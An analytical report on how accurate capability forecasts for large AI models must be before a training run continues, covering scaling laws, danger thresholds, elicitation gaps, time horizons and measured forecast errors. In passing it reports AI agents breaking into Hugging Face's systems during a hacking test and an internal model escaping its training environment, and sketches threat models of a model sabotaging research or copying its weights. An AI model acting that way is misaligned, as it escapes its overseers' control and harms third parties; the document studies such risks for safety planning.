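# How precise AI capability forecasts must be to justify continuing a training run

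## The decision to continue training and the case for relying on forecasts

An AI capability forecast is a prediction, made before an AI model is finished, of what it will be able to do. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use these forecasts to plan spending and judge safety. Suppose a company has tested its latest model and found that it lacks some dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems unaided. The company now plans a larger round of training, or has one under way, and someone must decide whether that training may proceed. Because the test results describe only the old model, the decision also requires a forecast of how the new one will differ.

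In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests "over the past few days", it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and write working attacks on them with no human involved. OpenAI stopped those internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model did have this level of ability. Both findings came from tests on a model that already existed. Forecasting is appealing because a developer might learn the same thing before training the model.

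### What a training run produces and how developers measure it

In a training run, a developer produces a model by adjusting its parameters using data over weeks or months. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, so anyone who copies them has the model. The run usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Training loss measures how poor these predictions are. If the model gave the word that came next a probability of one half, the loss on that word is about 0.69, rising to about 2.3 for a probability of one tenth.

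Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In many of these tasks, the model runs code and uses software tools, so it acts on computers before training ends.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to its training computation, or "compute". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives one for final loss, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the compute. More compute cannot reduce the loss below c. The exponent b is negative, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above c by the same proportion, which would be about 11 percent if b were −0.05.

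Raw compute understates progress because algorithms also improve, so effective compute adjusts training computation for those improvements. A run that uses twice as much computation as an earlier run, with a method that needs only half as much for the same result, has 4x the effective compute.

Test results can vary widely with the quality of elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws. Other testers then built better tools around the same model, and it exploited 71 percent at a single attempt.

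A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, calls its top level for hacking "Critical". A model reaches it if it can attack hardened systems unaided, as OpenAI feared Astra might, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a high-level goal. People define these thresholds, so real danger may begin below, at or above them.

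### The argument for relying on forecasts

Put in its most direct form, the optimist argument has four steps.

1. Performance improves along smooth curves as effective compute grows.
2. Small training runs are cheap, and a handful of them fix the shape of the curve.
3. Extending the curve to the size of the planned run gives the large model's performance before anyone trains it.
4. The developer therefore sees a dangerous capability coming, and can strengthen its safeguards, shrink the run or call it off.

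In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI described using far smaller models to predict GPT-4's loss and its performance on some coding problems. "We believe that accurately predicting future capabilities is important for safety," the company wrote. It planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before starting large training runs, and hoped the rest of the field would do the same. It also acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

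*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) later stated the premise with more confidence: "Scaling laws made the growth of capability predictable." The paper supports this by noting that loss falls as a power law. But loss is an average over a large amount of text, and a developer worried about hacking needs to predict hacking ability specifically.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting when one named ability will suddenly appear. The experiments used small models and abilities with a known precursor, an internal change in the network that appears before the ability does. Across 80 runs, the ability appeared about 1.19 times as far into training as the precursor, which gives a warning of roughly 15 percent of the run. In four evaluations, the predicted intervals contained the true moment 39 times out of 40. This is good evidence that abilities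 can be predictable even when they appear abruptly. The paper lists use on frontier models, the most capable ones, as not established, and a developer who wanted the same warning for autonomous hacking would first have to find its precursor.

OpenAI's record with its own thresholds also supports the fourth step. The company points out that it published its framework in December 2023, well before any model came near the levels in it, and that in June 2025 it set out stronger safeguards as its models approached the threshold for biology. This is a looser kind of foresight than a fitted forecast, since a company can watch successive models approach a threshold without fitting any curve, but the warning came early enough for OpenAI to plan around it.

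The strongest case for relying on forecasts may be practical. Careful studies of whether a model helps people do harm need human participants and can take months, while new models arrive week by week. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that repeating the full study at every stage could freeze the testing process, and proposes estimating a new model's harmful effect from its scores on familiar benchmarks, using data from older models. Waiting also gives competitors time to catch up or pull ahead. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Even a developer that continues training without a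 forecast is in effect predicting that the next model will stay below the threshold.

### The argument against

A critic can accept that the curves are smooth and still reject the conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, do so in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that the length of task AI systems can complete has followed a fairly smooth exponential curve, but they draw a comparison with nuclear fission. Adding a little uranium can smoothly raise the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces from just below one, where the reaction dies out, to just above one, where it runs away.

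Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that intelligence has a threshold of this kind, because the main difference between human and chimpanzee brains is that human brains are three or four times larger. They write that AI may need only a similar increase to cross it, or may need a new architecture and a decade of science. Nobody knows what took humans across the threshold, so developers are "flying blind, with no idea where the thresholds are". Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know the exact date of dangerous AI either, and in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* they class it among the "hard calls".

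An optimist can fairly reply that the human lineage is a single case, whereas the thresholds in company policies are written definitions with tests attached. A developer that doesn't know where runaway progress begins can still know how its model scores on a hacking benchmark. This reply works for the written thresholds, but it leaves open whether they are set in the right place and whether benchmark scores reflect what the model could do to a real target.

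The optimist's argument is weaker where it links loss to particular abilities. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that overall loss can follow a smooth power law while individual tasks improve, level off or even get worse with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that only 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly and predictably. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, likewise distinguishes total loss, which researchers can predict before training, from individual capabilities, where sudden transitions break the extrapolation. According to the review, researchers now also forecast specific behaviours directly, and one method uses small models to predict whether an ability will have appeared in models with up to 4x more compute. That is encouraging for a developer planning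 a 3x increase, but of little use for planning a 30x increase.

Barnett and Thiergart, writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a forecast's starting point, the model's current abilities, is also uncertain. Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but failing may only mean that the testers did not elicit it, as the jump from 5 to 71 percent illustrates. A forecast based on weak elicitation therefore starts too low. They also doubt that milder "precursor" abilities will reliably appear before dangerous ones. The gap between the two could be smaller than developers expect, so that the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test, or a single improvement could produce both at once.

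Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who does not oppose scaling, describes a practice closer to this picture than to the four steps. In Import AI's *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), after a decade of watching "wild new capabilities" emerge from added compute, he writes, "Each time we grow a larger system, we run tests on it." He uses the word "grow" deliberately because, in his account, nobody could have designed the result, so people find out what they have by testing it.

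These objections show that a smooth curve doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, but not how often forecasts fail or by how much. A 5 percent miss and a fivefold miss call for very different decisions. Barnett and Thiergart go further and claim that no amount of extra testing can overcome the limits within current methods, but their examples alone don't support such a strong claim. The possibility of failure justifies caution, but a developer needs measured forecast errors to decide how much.

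### Three moments at which crossing a threshold can do harm

The harm from a wrong forecast depends on whether the model passes the threshold during training, while in use inside the company, or after release.

During training, the weights are already on the developer's servers, where a thief could copy them. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could steal the weights of leading models. Security concerns can also delay a run before it begins. Anthropic delayed its pretraining "primarily" to improve the security around the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision.

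Once reinforcement learning starts, the model's own actions become a second source of harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as to release. OpenAI had paused certain frontier training for two weeks that summer, after AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI paused training again in September after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

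Internal use begins when the developer's own staff and systems start to rely on the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The public does not see the model at this stage, yet the model may have more access than any customer would give it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the privileged tasks it may perform, including AI research, generating training data, safety research and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A model that pursued its own goals could sabotage that research or copy its weights elsewhere, and an employee could misuse the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) covers these dangers and notes that the companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 agreed to assess risks before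 release and, "as appropriate, before and during training".

Releasing a model exposes it to far more possible attackers, including criminals and hostile governments, but the developer also has far more room to react beforehand. If tests on the finished model reveal a dangerous ability, the company can withhold the model or restrict it, as OpenAI did when it at first reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The company then loses money and time because it discovered the ability late. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning for misuse, provided that the tests are thorough and nobody has stolen the weights. They reject it for a misaligned model, because training and using a powerful one inside the company could itself lead to a loss of control.

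Discovering a dangerous capability late therefore does the least harm when release is the only danger. If someone copies the weights halfway through the run, withholding the model from release does not undo the theft. Protection also takes time to build (Anthropic allowed itself at least six weeks), so a developer that learns from a mid-run test that it needs more protection has to stop the run to get that time. The risk varies within a run, because an early version of a model is usually far weaker than the final one and has no tools to act with during pretraining. Still, a developer whose only safeguard is the option not to release needs its forecast to be right from the first day on which a stolen copy, or the model's own actions, could do serious damage.

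### Margin against error

Both arguments depend on two quantities. The margin is the distance between the forecast capability and the capability threshold. The forecast error is the actual capability minus the forecast, so it is positive when the model is stronger than predicted.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 60 percent on a hacking test and forecasts that the finished model will score 45, a margin of 15 points. If the model scores 10 points above the forecast, at 55, it is still below the threshold. If it scores 20 points above, at 65, it has crossed the threshold with protections meant for a weaker model. If it scores 20 points below, at 25, the developer may have taken precautions it did not need, but the model remains below the threshold.

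The same average error can therefore support opposite decisions. If forecasts are typically off by 20 points, this developer has good reason to continue when the model always scores below the forecast, but has reason to stop and prepare first when the model always scores above it.

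## Measuring the distance from the current model to a danger threshold

A developer can measure the margin only if the threshold, the current model and the forecast are expressed in the same unit. In the hacking example, all three were points on one test, but real thresholds are usually first written in words. For example, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes a threshold from the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model would reach it if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody has fitted a scaling law to that ability, so the developer has to track some other quantity, and the quantities that are easiest to forecast tend to be the least closely related to the danger.

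### Choosing a unit

The easiest way to measure the distance is in benchmark points. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can run on every new model, so a developer soon has a long series of scores to extrapolate from. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such scores rank models but don't measure how far apart they are. Someone who answers six maths questions out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who answers four, but it would be absurd to call them 50 percent better. Likewise, a rise from 45 to 60 on a hacking test might be a small improvement, or it might be the difference between attacks that fail and attacks that work.

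Capability indexes combine many benchmarks into one number. The research group Epoch AI treats a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. With α at 1, a model that scores 27 percent is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 88 percent is two units above it. These distances depend on the shape of the curve, which is a convention, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the data just as well. Anthropic also merges many tests into one score. Its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 169.12 and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 167.93. Nobody knows how to convert that 1.19-point gap into an ability to make a weapon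 or break into a network.

Effective compute is easier to forecast because the developer chooses much of it. Before a run starts, the developer knows how much computation it plans to use and can estimate how much its newer methods will add. But as Stein-Perlman points out, developers infer effective compute from benchmark results, so the noise in those results carries over into the estimate. Developers also can't tell from effective compute alone which abilities the extra compute will produce.

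Anthropic's 2024 policy used this unit for part of its threshold on AI research. A model would cross that threshold if it caused effective compute to grow as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at 35x a year, the product of 4.2x from more computation, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from better post-training. Two years of such growth is roughly 1,000x. But the post-training figure was an informal estimate. If the true figure were 2x, average growth would be about 24x a year and the threshold would fall by almost half, to about 550x.

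A time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. Horizons have grown steadily enough to extrapolate, doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). People unfamiliar with benchmarks can also understand the unit.

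Its tasks are much tidier than most work, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained, with success criteria a computer can check, and mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new hire or freelancer with little context could do in eight hours, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between fields. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation. An attacker who can try a hundred times also does not need 80 percent reliability,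 so the longer horizon may be more relevant for some dangers.

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length rises from about 2 minutes to about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer who measures a margin in doublings also needs to know which part of the scale they cover.

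Human uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model's help, is the measure closest to what the weapons threshold describes. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to speed up software that trains AI. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This result is meaningful, but each new measurement requires people and working days, so there are few of them. Expert judgement is also labour-intensive, and it often gives only a pass or a fail. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

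A developer needs a measure it can extrapolate, a measure that describes the danger, and a way to convert between them. For example, a developer might forecast the time horizon perfectly but not know whether novices become dangerous with a 20-hour model or an 80-hour one. Its margin would still be uncertain by two doublings.

### From a worded threshold to a test score

Anthropic's 2024 policy made the wording of its weapons threshold more testable by comparing what attackers could achieve using the full model against what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. Running that comparison in full would mean letting novices try to build a weapon, which would be slow and dangerous, so developers use substitutes. Anthropic combines automated tests with tests involving human experts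 and participants for its most capable models. For Haiku 5.5, a small model behind the frontier, it relied on automated tests alone.

Someone then has to set a warning level, which is a score on the substitutes, deliberately below the capability threshold, at which the developer must act. Anthropic staff have called this a "yellow line", where the company can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, and the threshold itself a "red line", where the ability is definitely present. In the earlier hacking example, with a threshold of 60 and a forecast of 45, a warning level of 40 would require the developer to act even if the forecast were exactly right.

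Many warning tests are far easier than the dangerous ability they stand in for, so they are most informative when models fail them. A model that can't finish a short, clearly described programming task despite good elicitation is very unlikely to be able to run a research programme on its own. A pass is much less informative, because the dangerous ability might be one training run away or five. Later models will usually pass too, and once scores level off, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate.

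Anthropic's 2024 policy included a checkpoint for whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. By early 2026, METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, above that range. Yet in autumn 2026 Anthropic placed the stronger Opus 5.5 below its higher threshold for AI research. The checkpoint was a sensible trigger for closer study, but it could not measure how far a model was from that threshold.

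Even after the tests are over, it can be hard to establish whether a given score was a warning level or the threshold itself. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards once a model succeeded on more than 50 percent of certain autonomy tasks of two to eight hours. In its report on Claude 3 Opus, the company described its results on five such tasks in terms of a "yellow line". Stein-Perlman objected that the policy had made this line the threshold itself and that Anthropic had relabelled it. An Anthropic researcher involved in the policy replied that the company used "yellow line" to mean the test score that stood for the threshold.

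Another commenter then reread the documents and took the threshold to be 50 percent success across the whole class of tasks, of which the five were only a sample. On that reading, Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation, and Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had been ambiguous. Nobody in the exchange believed Claude 3 Opus had crossed the threshold.

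The commenter who settled the question still thought the five tasks made a poor warning level, because they came from the same class as the threshold and were not clearly easier. A model that succeeds on 60 percent of the whole class is already over the threshold, but it would pass two or fewer of five independent tasks drawn at random about 32 percent of the time. Counting a task as passed after one success in ten attempts makes the test more cautious, since a task with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt would then count as passed about 65 percent of the time. Even so, a developer could not state the margin at the pass mark without knowing how hard these five tasks were compared with the rest of the class.

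### Finding the starting point

The current model's position is also an estimate. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how wide the uncertainty can be. In a study of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the probability that a model completes a task as σ(β(log h − log t)). Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, meaning the task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the model's results on about 230 tasks.

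For Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is about 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is nearly two years of progress at two doublings a year. The interval extends about 2.5 doublings above the central estimate but only 1.2 below it.

Suppose a developer had set a threshold at a 40-hour horizon. At the central estimate, Opus 4.6 would be 1.7 doublings below it, or about ten months away at the same pace. If the true horizon were 5.3 hours, the developer would have nearly a year and a half. If it were 66 hours, the model would already be 0.7 doublings past the threshold. This range reflects uncertainty about the current model's horizon, before anyone forecasts the next model.

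The interval extends so high because testers can set an upper bound on an ability only with tasks that the model fails. METR's suite had just 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and none longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure of 12 hours literally, and noted that METR had guessed the human completion time for many of the long tasks instead of measuring it.

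Reasonable choices in the analysis also change the central estimate. When METR left out tasks that are publicly available online, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The main cause was a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. When METR counted every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record was strictly better, because the fitted curve could then drop more steeply. The human times are also noisy, with METR's analysis suggesting that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within about three times the task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by around 30 percent, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60 percent.

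A developer can't assume the 66-hour figure is too pessimistic just because most of METR's corrections would lower it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. So a developer could know fairly well how fast the horizon grows and still be uncertain about its current length by more than a factor of two.

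Errors in the human completion times matter less if the threshold comes from the same task suite. If the times are all too long by the same factor, the model's horizon and the threshold are both too high by that factor, and the number of doublings between them is unchanged. But if the threshold comes from outside the suite, for example from a judgement that a real attack needs a month of expert work, the full error affects the measured distance.

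In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave METR's updated results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, 3.6 doublings take about 13 months instead of nearly two years. An interval as wide as Opus 4.6's would cover fewer months of progress, but a margin of any given size would also run out sooner.

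### The elicitation gap

Estimates of this distance depend on how well the testers used the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scored about 33 percent with a simple set-up and about 62 percent with the best public one. Anthropic updated the model under the same name during that year, so the set-up may not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer with a threshold at 60 percent would have calculated a margin of about 27 points from the first result and none from the second.

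Developers have sometimes known that their test results understated their models' capabilities. In its report on Claude 3, Anthropic expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities, and wrote that further training and better prompting could raise them considerably. It later acknowledged that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The Anthropic researcher who answered Stein-Perlman accepted that the under-elicitation was significant but argued that the model was too far from the thresholds for it to matter. Stein-Perlman also thought that better elicitation was unlikely to have changed the outcome of those tests. The researcher's argument is reasonable when the margin is large, but it weakens as models approach the thresholds.

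Testers now work harder to close the gap. METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses software tools that suit the model and fixes avoidable failures. It then runs the main test and checks whether the model had a large enough budget to finish. This usually takes at least one or two weeks. The process shows what the model can do on METR's tasks, but other people may find more productive ways to use it. In March 2026, Cotra cited AI agents that had built a C compiler and converted a large game to new code, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Both projects were unusually well specified, which probably explains part of the difference between their length and a 12-hour horizon.

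A developer can allow for weak elicitation by estimating the gap between the model's current score and the score it could reach with better elicitation, then adding that gap to the current score before making a forecast. But the estimate comes from older models and tools, and the best technique for the new model may not exist yet. New techniques can therefore widen the gap after release, even if the developer does no further training.

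### Where leading models stood in late 2026

By late 2026, some models had passed published thresholds, and their distance from the remaining ones was in dispute. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the higher one. Models with the same official status can still differ widely in capability. Anthropic estimates that Haiku 5.5 is well below Opus 5.5 at the skills needed to develop new biological weapons, and it gives Opus 5.5 broader safeguards.

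When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it placed the model below its higher threshold for AI research. In early November, it wrote in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Its July 2026 policy defines this as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress had roughly doubled in pace, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company and an informed outsider therefore disagree about whether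 any margin is left, even though the threshold is numerical.

| Area | Published threshold | Models | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic's CB-1: significant help in making known weapons, for someone with a basic technical background | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Treated as passed |
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic's CB-2, the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 | Below |
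| Cyber | OpenAI's "Critical" level: unaided attacks on hardened systems | Astra | Not ruled out in August, passed on 1 September |
| AI research | Anthropic's higher threshold: doing the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speeding it up | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Below, in Anthropic's assessments at release |
| AI research | Anthropic's measure of dramatic acceleration: progress at twice the earlier rate because of AI | Anthropic's AI systems in use inside the company | Not ruled out: "may imminently meet" according to Anthropic, already passed according to Cotra |

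## How large the errors of capability forecasts have been

A developer that knows what its current model can do must still predict what the next one will do. Forecasts have been most accurate for training loss and less accurate for individual benchmarks, and some of the largest errors have been in forecasts about agents. Most of these forecasts came from fitted curves. People and panels who forecast by judgement have a separate record.

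### Training loss

The best-known successful forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI fitted the scaling law L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, so the forecast could have informed a decision to continue the run but not the decision to start it. OpenAI reports that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and shows the result in a graph, but gives no numerical error.

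A small error in predicted loss can correspond to a large error in compute. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss of a model about eight times as large as the biggest. But the curves diverged when they repeated the fit on independent samples of runs and extrapolated much further. The estimates of c, the loss that no amount of compute can remove, varied widely between samples.

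Suppose one sample of small runs gives L = 1.7 + 2C^(−0.05) and another gives L = 1.2 + 2.5C^(−0.039). Between C = 1 and C = 100, the two curves never differ by more than 0.003, so it would be hard to tell them apart using small runs in that range. At C = 1,000,000, which is 10,000 times the largest small run, the first curve gives a loss of 2.70 and the second 2.66. On the first curve, a developer would need about 2.4 times as much compute to close this 0.04 gap. If the developer's margin were a doubling of effective compute, this error alone would exceed it.

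Careful preparation reduces such errors. Lourie and colleagues found that the most important step was tuning the training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw one, but it extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it became accurate. Trying this many combinations is practical because small runs take little compute. They estimate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million.

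The choice of formula also affects the error, even in short extrapolations. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tested several formulas on seven large runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the 400 runs used to fit them. The paper's own formula matched the accuracy of one that other researchers had designed for that data set, and it was substantially more accurate than the widely used "Chinchilla" formula, which adds separate terms for model size and amount of data.

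These results concern pretraining, but models learn much of what makes them capable agents later, during reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits one law to both stages. To test it, the researchers left out all the runs of one model size, refitted the law to the others and predicted the missing runs. They treat the error at their largest size, 680 million parameters, as the minimum to expect when extending the law to 1 or 2 billion. A developer can do the same by leaving its largest completed model out of the fit and treating the resulting error as the minimum to expect for the next one.

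### Coding problems

Low loss on code doesn't tell a developer which programs a model can write. OpenAI therefore also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. This time the small models used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the fitted formula was:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α · C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that produce working code. E_P is the average over a chosen set of problems, P, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm of a 50 percent pass rate is −0.69 and that of a 5 percent pass rate is −3.0, so the left-hand side shrinks towards zero as the model improves. It follows the same kind of power law as the amount by which the loss exceeds c.

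OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than OpenAI predicted.

OpenAI's forecast covered a thousandfold increase in compute, which is a hundred times larger than the increase a developer planning a tenfold scale-up would need to forecast. But OpenAI included only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given a large number of attempts. It left out the rest because the forecast used the logarithm of the pass rate, which is not finite when the pass rate is zero.

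Making more attempts only partly solves this problem. If a small model's true pass rate is one in 10,000, testers who make 1,000 attempts have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no successes, the same result they would get from a model that could never do the task. OpenAI's method therefore gives no forecast for an ability that the small models appear to lack, which is the kind of ability a developer worried about unaided attacks on hardened systems needs to forecast. Using a slightly smaller model to predict when such an ability will first appear is a different technique.

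### Individual benchmarks

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a longer extrapolation, in which Meta forecast its largest Llama 3 model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Meta first used small models, trained with up to 10^22 arithmetic operations, to relate training compute to the probability that a model gives the correct answer. It then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert this probability into accuracy. The final model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models, and scored slightly above the forecast.

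Two things made Meta's task easier. For the second step, it also used its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small runs, so it did not have to extend the S-shaped curve as far. The best scores on ARC Challenge were also close to the maximum. GPT-4 had scored 96.3 percent, and a forecast near that level could be at most about four points too low.

The best numerical evidence that capability forecasts can be accurate comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from compute with the formula −log(Q) = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. They tested the formula on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit it. Across 12 benchmarks, the error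 averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school maths problems). A more flexible curve had an average error of 2.5 points, though it was more accurate on half of the benchmarks.

A developer with a 15-point margin could tolerate any of these errors, but the test conditions were favourable. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of data to model size fixed and excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above random guessing. Small errors also matter more when scores are low. On LBPP, a coding benchmark, the forecast missed by 1.5 points, but that was 13 percent of the score because the models solved only about one problem in nine.

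Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. David Owen found this in 2024 using BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), he could predict overall performance from compute, but not performance on individual tasks. Forecasting one dangerous ability is more like predicting performance on a single task than predicting an average.

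In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found that performance improved predictably on 18 of 46 individual tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend. Trends also depended on the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one research group's scores changed direction as its models' loss fell, while another group's scores improved steadily. The two groups used several of the same training data sets, but their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

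The 39 percent figure is a share of tasks, so it doesn't show how large the errors were. Some of the sudden jumps may also follow an S-shape, which the Apple formula can describe, but the formula can't describe a score that falls as compute grows. A developer needs evidence that its own task behaves like Apple's 12 tasks before relying on Apple's 2-point average.

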